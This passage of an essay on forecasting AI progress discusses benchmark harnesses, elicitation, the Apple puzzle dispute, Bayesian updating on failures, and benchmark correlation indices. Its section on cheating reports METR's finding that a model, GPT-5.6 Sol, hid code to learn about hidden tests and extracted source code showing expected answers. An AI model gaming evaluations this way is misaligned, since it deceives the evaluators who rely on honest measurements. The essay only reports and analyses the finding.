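|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better with reasoning effort set to none under the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort under the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

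ARC Prize regards both scores as valid measures of different things. The Standard harness tests all models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Its score is the better guide for forecasting what customers will be able to do, because customers can use those features. Forecasting the gap between two companies' models requires testing both under the same conditions.

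Many news reports ignored this distinction. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's did not. TNW, a technology news site, acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. That gain is still very large, but a forecaster who used the published comparison would have overstated it by more than half.

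Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize also informally predicted that AI systems would need considerably more moves than people, even on games they could solve. Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This result also comes from the Provider Adapter harness, so it counts against the prediction only for a model with that harness's memory features.

### Weak elicitation

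Sol's own low score had already turned out to be partly due to the settings it was run with. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company was puzzled to see a model that had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics do so badly at puzzle games. OpenAI turned on two settings that retain the model's reasoning and condense long histories. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

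The news site The Decoder reports that the new settings raised Sol's score to 38.3%, above the record of 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had recently set. OpenAI had an interest in this result, and Opus 5 may not have been tested with equivalent settings. But François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

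Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. A poor prompt, a missing tool or too little computing time can make it fall short, which leaves the score too low. To try to prevent this, METR first runs each model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model on a separate set of tasks, so that the adjustments aren't fitted to the test, and checks whether the model's budget was large enough.

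Even careful testers can only show that a model failed with the methods they tried. A genuine success is stronger evidence because the model did the task, although the cost or the number of attempts may limit what we can conclude from it.

Expected failures are especially likely to go unchecked. OpenAI looked into Sol's score because it was surprisingly low. A forecaster who had predicted a low score would have had little reason to question it, and might have counted it as a successful forecast even though it came from a problem with two settings. If people check only surprising results, some failures that weren't real stay in the record and make cautious forecasters look more accurate than they were.

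### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Probably the best-known argument over a false failure began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models had to list every move.

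The models could solve small and medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, though they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The Apple team concluded that the models' ability to reason had a fundamental limit, and many commentators took the paper as proof that the models didn't really reason at all.

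Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with the help of Claude. He objected that a tower of *n* discs takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so fifteen discs take 32,767, more than the models could write within their output limits. When he asked for a short program to print the moves instead, several models produced one. He also pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of characters have to cross in a small boat, are unsolvable with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple team had marked the models as failing them.

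Scoring a solution as correct only if every move is right can also make a small, constant error rate look like a sudden collapse. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time. It will complete an eight-disc tower, with 255 moves, about 77% of the time, and a ten-disc tower, with 1,023 moves, about 36% of the time. For fifteen discs, its chance is practically zero.

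Output limits don't explain every failure, since models also failed on towers whose solutions would have fitted easily. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) retested both puzzles. When River Crossing was restricted to solvable cases, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still struggled at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages. The River Crossing failure therefore came largely from unsolvable puzzles, while the Tower of Hanoi failure reflected a real weakness of those 2025 models in carrying out long procedures by hand. Whether that is a weakness in reasoning depends partly on whether writing a correct program counts as solving the puzzle.

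### Cheating

Models can also pass a test by breaking its rules. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

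Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It cheats in four, and of the other six, three succeed and three fail. The table shows its success rate under each way of treating the cheating attempts, next to METR's estimates for Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
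| Discard | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts left METR without any data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

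The choice affects both how forecasters would grade themselves and how models rank. If Sol had been the leading model at the end of 2026, Cotra's January median of 24 hours would have looked too high under the first estimate and too low under the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

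METR used other evidence, namely benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that this did not change its conclusions. The benchmark scores are useful as a second measurement, even though they come from the developer. The trend is less useful for checking a surprise, because a forecaster who dismisses any result that departs from it will also dismiss the first signs of a real acceleration.

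### Too few difficult tasks

Cheating made Sol's estimate so unreliable partly because METR had few very long tasks. METR had a similar shortage in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite then contained only 14 tasks of that length, so passing one more of them would raise a model's success rate in that range by seven percentage points. The task topics were also public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar material, perhaps without intending to.

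METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But in May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model passes most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of failures and on how the fitted curve extends beyond the data, so a jump from 20 hours to 60 may be mostly noise. The suite can also hide a real difference, because two models that pass nearly every task will get similar scores even if one is much more capable.

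The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 should raise this ceiling, though the title of their post still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That would be well above the old limit. But Sol's 11.3 hours from June came from a different set of tasks, so some of the apparent progress may come from the change of tasks.

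### What to do before revising a forecast

It helps to record a surprising result as a range, with the conditions that produce each end. Sol's horizon was 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes and 99.9% with its developer's memory features. If the original forecast specified the conditions, the forecaster can grade it against the matching figure. If it didn't, they should grade it against both and accept that the answer may be unclear. The record should also include the model version, the reasoning effort, the cost and who ran the test, so that later readers can tell whether the next score is comparable.

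A large revision should usually wait for a second test, which is most valuable when the first result was very surprising. Suppose a forecaster thinks that only 5 in 100 models of a certain kind have some ability. A test passes 90% of the models that have it and, through cheating or contamination, 10% of those that don't. Out of 100 models, the forecaster should expect an average of 4.5 to pass because they have the ability and 9.5 to pass without it, so only 32% of the passes would be genuine. If the models that passed take another test with the same error rates, 81% of those that pass again should have the ability. A forecaster who initially thought that half the models had the ability would expect 90% of the passes on the first test to be genuine.

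This calculation assumes that the two tests go wrong independently. Running SWE-bench Verified again would repeat the same flawed tests and reward the same memorised answers. A better check would use new, unpublished tasks, preferably with a different harness and different people grading. In the example, the forecaster could move from 5% to 32% after the first pass, then wait for the second result before revising further.

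## Weighing unexpected successes and expected failures as evidence

Once a result has been checked and holds up, the forecaster has to decide what it is evidence for. Suppose that AI systems solve a hard mathematics problem sooner than expected and fail a task that calls for judgment, as expected. One hypothesis is that whatever is improving the systems improves them at nearly everything, and judgment is further behind. Another is that progress is concentrated on tasks whose results are easy to check, in which case judgment could stay weak for years no matter how good the systems get at mathematics.

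### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. In its odds form it is

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(G\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(G)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid G)}$$

where *C* is the hypothesis that progress is concentrated, *G* is the hypothesis that it is general, and *E* is the result. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. A ratio above 1 favours *C*, a ratio below 1 favours *G*, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds where they were.

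The numbers below are illustrative. The forecaster starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely.

| Result | Probability if progress is general | Probability if concentrated | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "concentrated" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in mathematics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Failure of judgment | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 69% |

After both results, the odds are 2.25 to 1 in favour of concentrated progress, a probability of about 69%. The failure accounts for the entire change. The success doesn't change the odds because mathematics is easy to check and should advance under either hypothesis. Lowering the probability of the success to 0.1 under both hypotheses would make it far more surprising, but the ratio of the two probabilities would still be 1.

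Some sceptics expect AI to succeed in mathematics. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise meaningfully beyond domains where answers are easy to verify. He also mostly expected AI to beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take years. The best score by then was 40.7%, so he was too optimistic about mathematics. Someone who holds his view has no reason to abandon it when a model solves a hard mathematics problem.

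The same success can be strong evidence on a different question. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI after he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. If he had doubted that such systems could solve problems creatively at all, the solution was strong evidence that they could, because it would have been much less likely otherwise.

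The success is also evidence about the speed of progress. Suppose the forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and gives the mathematics success a probability of 0.7 if progress is fast and 0.3 if it is slow. These average to the 0.5 in the table. After the success, the probability of fast progress rises to 0.7. The forecaster should then expect the next milestones in mathematics sooner, but should be no more confident that judgment will follow.

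The two questions are partly linked, though. If progress is general and fast, judgment should have improved a good deal by now. Suppose the failure has a probability of 0.2 in that case and 0.6 if progress is general and slow, which still averages to the 0.4 in the table. Because the mathematics success has made fast progress more likely, the failure now has a probability of 0.32 under the general hypothesis, and observing it raises the probability of concentrated progress to 74% instead of 69%. It also lowers the probability of fast progress from 70% to 63%. A more impressive mathematics result therefore makes it harder to explain weak judgment by saying that general progress has not got that far yet.

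### Failures that everyone expected

An expected failure can raise the probability of a hypothesis only slightly, because no result can multiply that probability by more than 1/*P*(*E*), where *P*(*E*) is the probability the forecaster gave the result beforehand. If the forecaster gave a failure a 90% probability, that factor is 1.11, so the failure can raise a hypothesis from 50% to at most 56%. The increase is usually smaller. If the failure had a probability of 88% under one hypothesis and 92% under the other, the second hypothesis would rise from 50% to 51%.

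The dispute over Apple's puzzle experiments was partly about how likely a system that can reason would be to fail them. In a passage quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*, Kevin Bryan argued that nobody should expect a model to complete a Tower of Hanoi that takes an enormous number of moves, since one early mistake ruins the answer. He added that a person given five minutes for an hour's work would also offer an approximation. If he is right, failure was close to certain whether or not models can reason, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus treated the same results as strong evidence against language models because he thinks a system that could reason reliably would solve a classic puzzle. Bryan's argument is more convincing for the longest puzzles.

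#### Ten similar failures

Suppose that ten judgment tasks fail instead of one. If the failures were independent under each hypothesis, the forecaster would multiply ten ratios of 2.25 and get odds of about 3,300 to 1. Almost nobody should be that sure after ten tasks, because the tasks probably have something in common.

Suppose all ten tasks require the system to remember decisions it made days earlier. If progress is general, there is a 30% chance that systems still lack this ability and fail all ten, and otherwise they fail each task independently with a probability of 14%. If progress is concentrated, there is an 80% chance that they lack it, and otherwise they fail each task independently with a probability of 50%. The probability of failing any single task is still about 40% if progress is general and 90% if it is concentrated. But the probability of failing all ten is about 30% if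 progress is general and 80% if it is concentrated, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7. The first failure raises the forecaster's probability that progress is concentrated from 50% to 69%, and the other nine raise it only to 73%.

How strongly ten failures count against general progress depends on how likely they are to share a cause even if progress is general. If they could not share a cause, together they would be overwhelming evidence against general progress. A forecaster therefore learns more from a few tasks with little in common, such as haggling with a caterer, choosing a research question and cutting a short story by half, than from ten versions of the same task.

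### Sotala's surprising failures

Kaj Sotala (2025) drew the strong conclusion in the title of *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* from a list of simple mistakes. One task was a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three grid, with six named pieces and three empty squares. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves and lost track of pieces, even though it wrote that it had checked its answer several times. Four other models moved a piece diagonally. GPT-4.5 wrote that its 30 moves were the minimum, but the minimum is 15.

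Other models could not follow an instruction to ask one question at a time. OpenAI's o1 repeatedly lost at tic-tac-toe to the same trick. In a story Sotala was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet and later touched an item in its pocket as if she were still wearing it.

Sotala thinks that models retrieve a familiar pattern and apply it without analyzing the specific problem. When he first asked Claude in general terms how to find the shortest solution to such a puzzle, it named a suitable algorithm. When he then gave it the concrete puzzle, it wrote a program that found the 15 moves. Without the general question as a hint, it didn't use the algorithm. He concludes that the failures are strong evidence that current methods won't reach AGI without some new breakthrough. He also says that if later models pass every test on his list, this will be "zero evidence" that they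 can reach AGI.

Sotala's list of failures may be weaker evidence than its length suggests. Several items (the puzzle, tic-tac-toe, the jacket) require keeping track of where things are, so they may share a cause. One of his readers pointed out that models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have improved, and expected the correlated failures to disappear together. Sotala also collected the failures from his own use and other people's posts, and anyone who searches a capable system for silly mistakes will find some.

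People make such mistakes too. Another reader found the sliding puzzle's 15-move solution using only typed text, as a model must, but repeatedly forgot where pieces were. The failures are therefore less surprising from a system that can reason, and weaker evidence that a system lacks that ability.

#### Why expected updates must cancel out

The second claim seems to conflict with a consequence of Bayes' rule, often called conservation of expected evidence. Before a test, the average of the probabilities a forecaster might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is, has to equal the probability they hold now:

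$$P(C)=P(\text{failure})\,P(C\mid \text{failure})+P(\text{success})\,P(C\mid \text{success})$$

In the first example, the system had an overall 65% chance of failing the judgment task and a 35% chance of succeeding. A failure would raise the forecaster's probability for "concentrated" from 50% to 69%, and a success would lower it to 14%. The average of 69% and 14%, weighted by those chances, is 50%. If a success would have left the probability at 50%, a failure could not have changed it either. So anyone who counts failure on a test as evidence for a hypothesis must count success on that test as some evidence against it.

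However, the two updates can differ greatly in size, so part of Sotala's position still holds. He says the failures were surprising, given everything else the models can do. Suppose someone initially gives a 30% chance that AGI needs a breakthrough, and thinks a model has a 15% chance of failing a simple task if it does and a 1% chance if it doesn't. A failure would raise their estimate from 30% to 87%, whereas a success would lower it only to 27%.

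Three-point drops add up, even though each one is easy to ignore. With these numbers, 18 independent successes cancel one failure. A fair count would include the many simple tests that models pass and no one writes about.

This defence also stops applying after repeated failures. Once five models have failed a puzzle, a forecaster should expect the next similar model to fail too, so a success would be informative.

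#### Training on published tests

Sotala's best defence is that publishing the tests changes what success on them shows. He expected that AI companies might fix these failures as soon as they read about them, and he thinks training a model on any one of the tasks would be trivial. Success would then show only that a developer had trained on the task.

We can calculate the effect of this with the figures from the first example, replacing "concentrated" with Sotala's view. We also assume that a model always passes if its developer trained it on the task or a close copy.

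| Chance that the developer trained on the task | Probability of Sotala's view after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 69% |
| 50% | 41% | 69% |
| 90% | 49% | 69% |
| 100% | 50% | cannot happen |

As it becomes more likely that the developer trained on the task, a success becomes weaker evidence, while a failure becomes rarer but remains equally strong evidence. The cancelling rule holds in every row. But a success provides no evidence only if the developer certainly trained on the task. If there is an even chance that it did, Sotala should still update by nine points after a success.

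Some tasks are more likely than others to be targeted by such training. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers aimed at particular capabilities. Puzzles and instructions about message length are plausible targets. But in one of Sotala's examples, Claude described a fisheries officer for a role-playing game and treated a search of a fish database as something that might trigger an investigation. Developers seem unlikely to train against that kind of mistake, so if later models stop making it, Sotala should count that as evidence against his view.

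One crux for him was whether larger models would again generalise better at the rate they once had. If they did, he would take the idea that scaling could lead to AGI more seriously. He had also been 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture. While arguing the other side in the comments, he realised that a model could learn to check habitually whether anything it had written contradicted what came before, and he cut his confidence to "30% at most". This argument, without any new test, shifted his odds as much as a result with a likelihood ratio of about 5 would justify.

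#### Fresh tasks

A forecaster can write new tasks to make sure that a model doesn't succeed because it was trained on them. They would keep the tasks unpublished, record a probability of success for each, run each new model on them, and then replace them. A success could still come from training on something similar.

One way to produce tasks that are new to a model is to use natural variations of simple problems, as *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) does. Another is to generate problems at random, so that no model has seen them. Neither method fully settles what counts as new, because nobody has a principled way to say what is unfamiliar to a model that has absorbed much of human knowledge.

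A small test from 2026 shows why new questions are appealing as tests and how quickly they stop being new. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by the blogger chorrocks, reports 89 runs of a question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In one run in April, DeepSeek R1 reached that answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk". This looks very much like the failure that Sotala described. But R1 was already an old model, and by the second round the question was public, so any developer could have trained on it.

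Fresh tasks would also make Sotala's broader prediction easier to grade. He expects models to keep showing puzzling deficiencies in important tasks they haven't trained on, however many failures developers fix. One new silly mistake would seem to confirm this, and someone will always find one. A better version would state a rate, for example that next year's best model will fail at least 10 of 100 new tasks that most ten-year-olds can do.

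#### How later models did

Readers tried some of Sotala's examples, or close relatives of them, on other models during 2025 and reported the results in the comments.

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle | o3 | Solved it by writing a search program |
| Sliding puzzle | o4-mini-high | Gave 15 moves, and a valid list when asked |
| Sliding puzzle | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Described the right method, didn't carry it out, and answered 23 |
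| Tic-tac-toe | GPT-5 | Lost in the usual way |
| Tic-tac-toe | GPT-5 with extended thinking | Blocked the trick and won |
| Checking a ten-sentence limit | Claude Opus 4 | Repeatedly marked messages under the limit as breaking it |

The models that solved the puzzle chose a search method without a hint, which Claude 3.7 had failed to do. Before changing his mind about reasoning models, Sotala had predicted that they would come to solve such puzzles reliably without necessarily getting much better at anything else, so these successes fit his original view and its rival equally well. The length limit is a better test because he expected little improvement there, and Opus 4's mistake is some evidence for his original view. These were all informal trials, mostly single attempts, on models that companies have long since replaced.

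Evidence from 2026 about simple mistakes in general is mixed. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, reports that the first models had roughly reached human level on SimpleBench, a set of simple reasoning tasks, up from about half that a year and a half earlier. He warns that developers can optimise models for such tests in ways that don't generalise. In the same month Fu (2026), in *Opus 4.6's Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild*, described serious reasoning errors that kept recurring during a week of work with Claude, although he uses other agents to check its output.

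The SimpleBench trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems can't do simple reasoning. Fu's report shows that errors in simple reasoning still occurred in practice, but a week of one person's work doesn't provide a failure rate to compare with those of earlier models.

### An essay that named its tests in advance

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (June 2024), another LessWrong essay, took up nearly the same question a year before Sotala. It asked whether language models can reason generally, meaning think carefully, step by step, in situations that are new to them. If they can't, and neither scale nor added tools would fix it, AGI is at least one breakthrough away and short timelines are less plausible.

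He picked the three results he found most convincing as evidence against generality. Models did badly at blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which the solver rearranges a stack of coloured blocks; at planning trips and scheduling meetings; and at the ARC visual puzzles, which smart people find reasonably easy. Most tellingly, the success rate fell almost to zero when researchers disguised the blocks problem with unfamiliar words so that a model couldn't rely on examples it had seen.

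He also wrote down what would count as evidence for each side. He expected progress on the ARC puzzles, which then carried a $500,000 prize, to be very informative. If the next generation of models was substantially better at multi-step reasoning, that would favour generality. Little improvement would strengthen the case made by sceptics such as Chollet and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. Listing both outcomes in advance makes it harder for a forecaster to count failures as evidence while ignoring successes.

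Within four months, OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and Kambhampati's own group had tested it. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), the author's follow-up, reports the results.

| Test | Best or comparable earlier result | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 57.6% | 97.8% |
| Disguised blocksworld | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| ARC, public puzzles | 9% (GPT-4o) | 21.2% |

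The ARC gain was less impressive than it looks, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, had also reached 21% by then. A reader found that the study behind the scheduling evidence was full of errors, including a meeting problem that left out a travel time needed for the solution. One of the three arguments against generality therefore rested on a faulty test, and the main evidence for an update came from the blocks results.

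The author then revised every probability he had published.

| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models alone reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% | 2.3 |
| Next generation, with tools, reaches 85% on ARC | 60% | 75% | 2.0 |
| The generation after that, with tools, does so | 75% | 90% | 3.0 |
| Current architecture, with tools, can eventually do original AI research | 65% | 80% | 2.2 |

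He had given 75% to a fifth forecast, that models would keep improving on blocksworld and ARC as they scaled, and it came true. The last column, calculated from his probabilities, shows how many times more likely the new evidence would have to be if each forecast were right than if it were wrong to justify his update. For original AI research the ratio is about 2. He wrote that the results should shift opinion significantly, but this is a moderate update, which seems right because rearranging disguised blocks is very different from doing research.

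He hadn't said in advance how large an improvement would count as substantial, or how likely he thought one was under each hypothesis. He had also been waiting for a larger next-generation model, but the model that changed his mind was o1, which one reader noted was probably built on a base model of about the same scale as GPT-4o. Its gains were therefore better evidence that training models to reason works than that language models would scale "straight to AGI", as he concluded.

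He was careful about failures, too. When a reader pointed to a new and very hard mathematics benchmark on which no model scored above 5 to 10%, he replied that this didn't surprise him. He had claimed only that o1-preview removed the best evidence that models can't reason about new problems at all, and low scores on extremely hard mathematics were likely whether or not they can. He then began collecting his own evidence. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, which gathers his posts on the subject, includes a first experiment from January 2025 on whether models can do research on their own. He next planned a larger study in which models would work out the rules of randomly generated systems, which could not have been in their training data.

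#### Incapacity or unreliability

In April 2025 the same author replied to Sotala that it is very hard to tell whether language models are incapable of this kind of generalisation or just unreliable at it, in which case they will become more reliable as their other abilities improve. He thought there were reasonable arguments on both sides. He doubted that trouble with keeping track of a game board, staying consistent over a long conversation or searching through many possible moves reflected a fundamental limit, because models had improved at all three from one to the next.

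A single failure does little to distinguish the two. His 2024 essay cites an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that a model with a 5% chance of error at each step will usually fail a 15-step task. Such a model succeeds 46% of the time, while a model incapable of the task always fails, so one failure favours incapacity by less than 2 to 1. Five independent failures favour it by about 22 to 1. Repeated runs of one task can therefore be informative if the errors are random. METR found that GPT-5 always passed some tasks of a given length and always failed others, which suggests that errors are often not random.

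The author also argued that people have repeatedly named something language models can't do and then seen the next models do it, as had happened to him within four months. Sotala answered that the record can also support the opposite conclusion. For as long as these models have existed, sceptics have complained that the models apply ever more sophisticated templates without producing new reasoning. Each new model's scores have led someone to announce that this one is different, and users have then run into the same kinds of mistake.

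Both accounts of the record are plausible because they rely on different observations. Models keep passing the particular tests that sceptics name, while users keep finding new failures of a similar kind. Measuring each new generation's failure rate on simple, unpublished tasks would help decide between the two accounts. A steady fall in that rate would point to unreliability. If the rate stayed level while scores on published tests kept rising, Sotala would have much better evidence than his original list.

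## How much performance on one task says about another

When an AI system beats the forecast on one task, the forecaster has to decide how far to raise the forecasts for other tasks. The surprise should raise all of them if a single ability lies behind every task, and none of them if each task needs a separate ability. Researchers have tried to find out which is closer to the truth by studying how scores on different benchmarks correlate.

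### A model with one ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from the assumption of a single ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses it to give each AI model one number that summarises its results on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, in which the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

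$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

In this equation, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets the slope of the curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is shallow if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, and steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly once models reach that level. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty.

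Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose a forecaster expects the next AI model to have an ECI of 145, and it then scores 72% on ARC-AGI instead of the expected 48%. If the equation is right, the model's ECI is 150, and the forecaster should raise the forecast for WeirdML from 49% to 59%. This increase is smaller than the one on ARC-AGI only because WeirdML has a shallower slope. Apart from noise in the scores, an equation that uses a single ability to predict every score implies that a surprise on one benchmark should change the forecasts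 for all the others by the full amount that matches the new ECI.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Models with scores on several benchmarks make up for the gaps by showing how hard those benchmarks are relative to each other. The researchers fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores plus a small penalty for extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or amounts of computing. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others.

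The scale is arbitrary, since adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that, in theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of the intervals depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This is a problem for measuring the speed of progress, but less of one for predicting one benchmark from another, because the inputs and outputs of those predictions are benchmark scores.

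The single number predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it accounts for 71% of the variation on average, though it was fitted to those same scores. Ho and colleagues also used it to predict METR's time horizons, fitting a line on about 60% of the models and testing it on the rest. In that test, the single number accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Scores on SWE-bench Verified alone predicted the horizons worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks also involve a lot of software.

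Some of the prediction errors differed by developer. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google more for images.

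They also warn that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and leave out much economically useful work. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit without adding information. Ability estimates from such tests may be poor predictors of performance on tasks unlike any of them, such as planning a wedding.

### Burnham's second component

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used principal component analysis to look for further abilities in the data behind the ECI. This method combines the benchmark scores into weighted sums called components. The first component explains as much of the variance between models as possible, the second explains as much as possible of what remains, and so on. He reports that the first component explained about half of the variance and gave similar positive weights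 to the main benchmarks.

The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Its weights were positive for office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative for video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

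Burnham suggests two explanations for the large first component. The "deep" explanation is that improving one underlying ability improves every score. The "contingent" explanation is that there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both would produce similar correlations. Claude's profile is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that explanation is right, a change in what developers invest in could weaken the correlations.

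Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still do better at software engineering than their general ECI implies. In mathematics, however, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general ECI, a smaller gap than earlier models had.

These comparisons rely on separate indices for each field. Epoch AI holds each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed, then re-estimates a model's capability using only its mathematics or software scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the results can't show which field is improving faster, because the method scales each field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices also compare language models only with each other, so a weakness that all of them share will not appear.

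### Three tests of a common factor

Psychologists have studied how well people's performance on one task predicts their performance on another since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests correlate positively. The first principal component of their scores typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance. Three recent studies have applied similar methods to language models.

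Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, coding and PhD-level science. Among these models, a single component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores.

He then divided the models by period and analysed four of the benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven from the next six months, and 64% for four from after reasoning models arrived. He interprets the decline as growing specialisation.

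The last figure is weak evidence, as Krakauer acknowledges, because it comes from only four models. With random scores for four models on four benchmarks, the first component would typically account for around 60% of the variance. When he added the newer models to the older ones instead of analysing them separately, the first component still accounted for over 90% of the variance.

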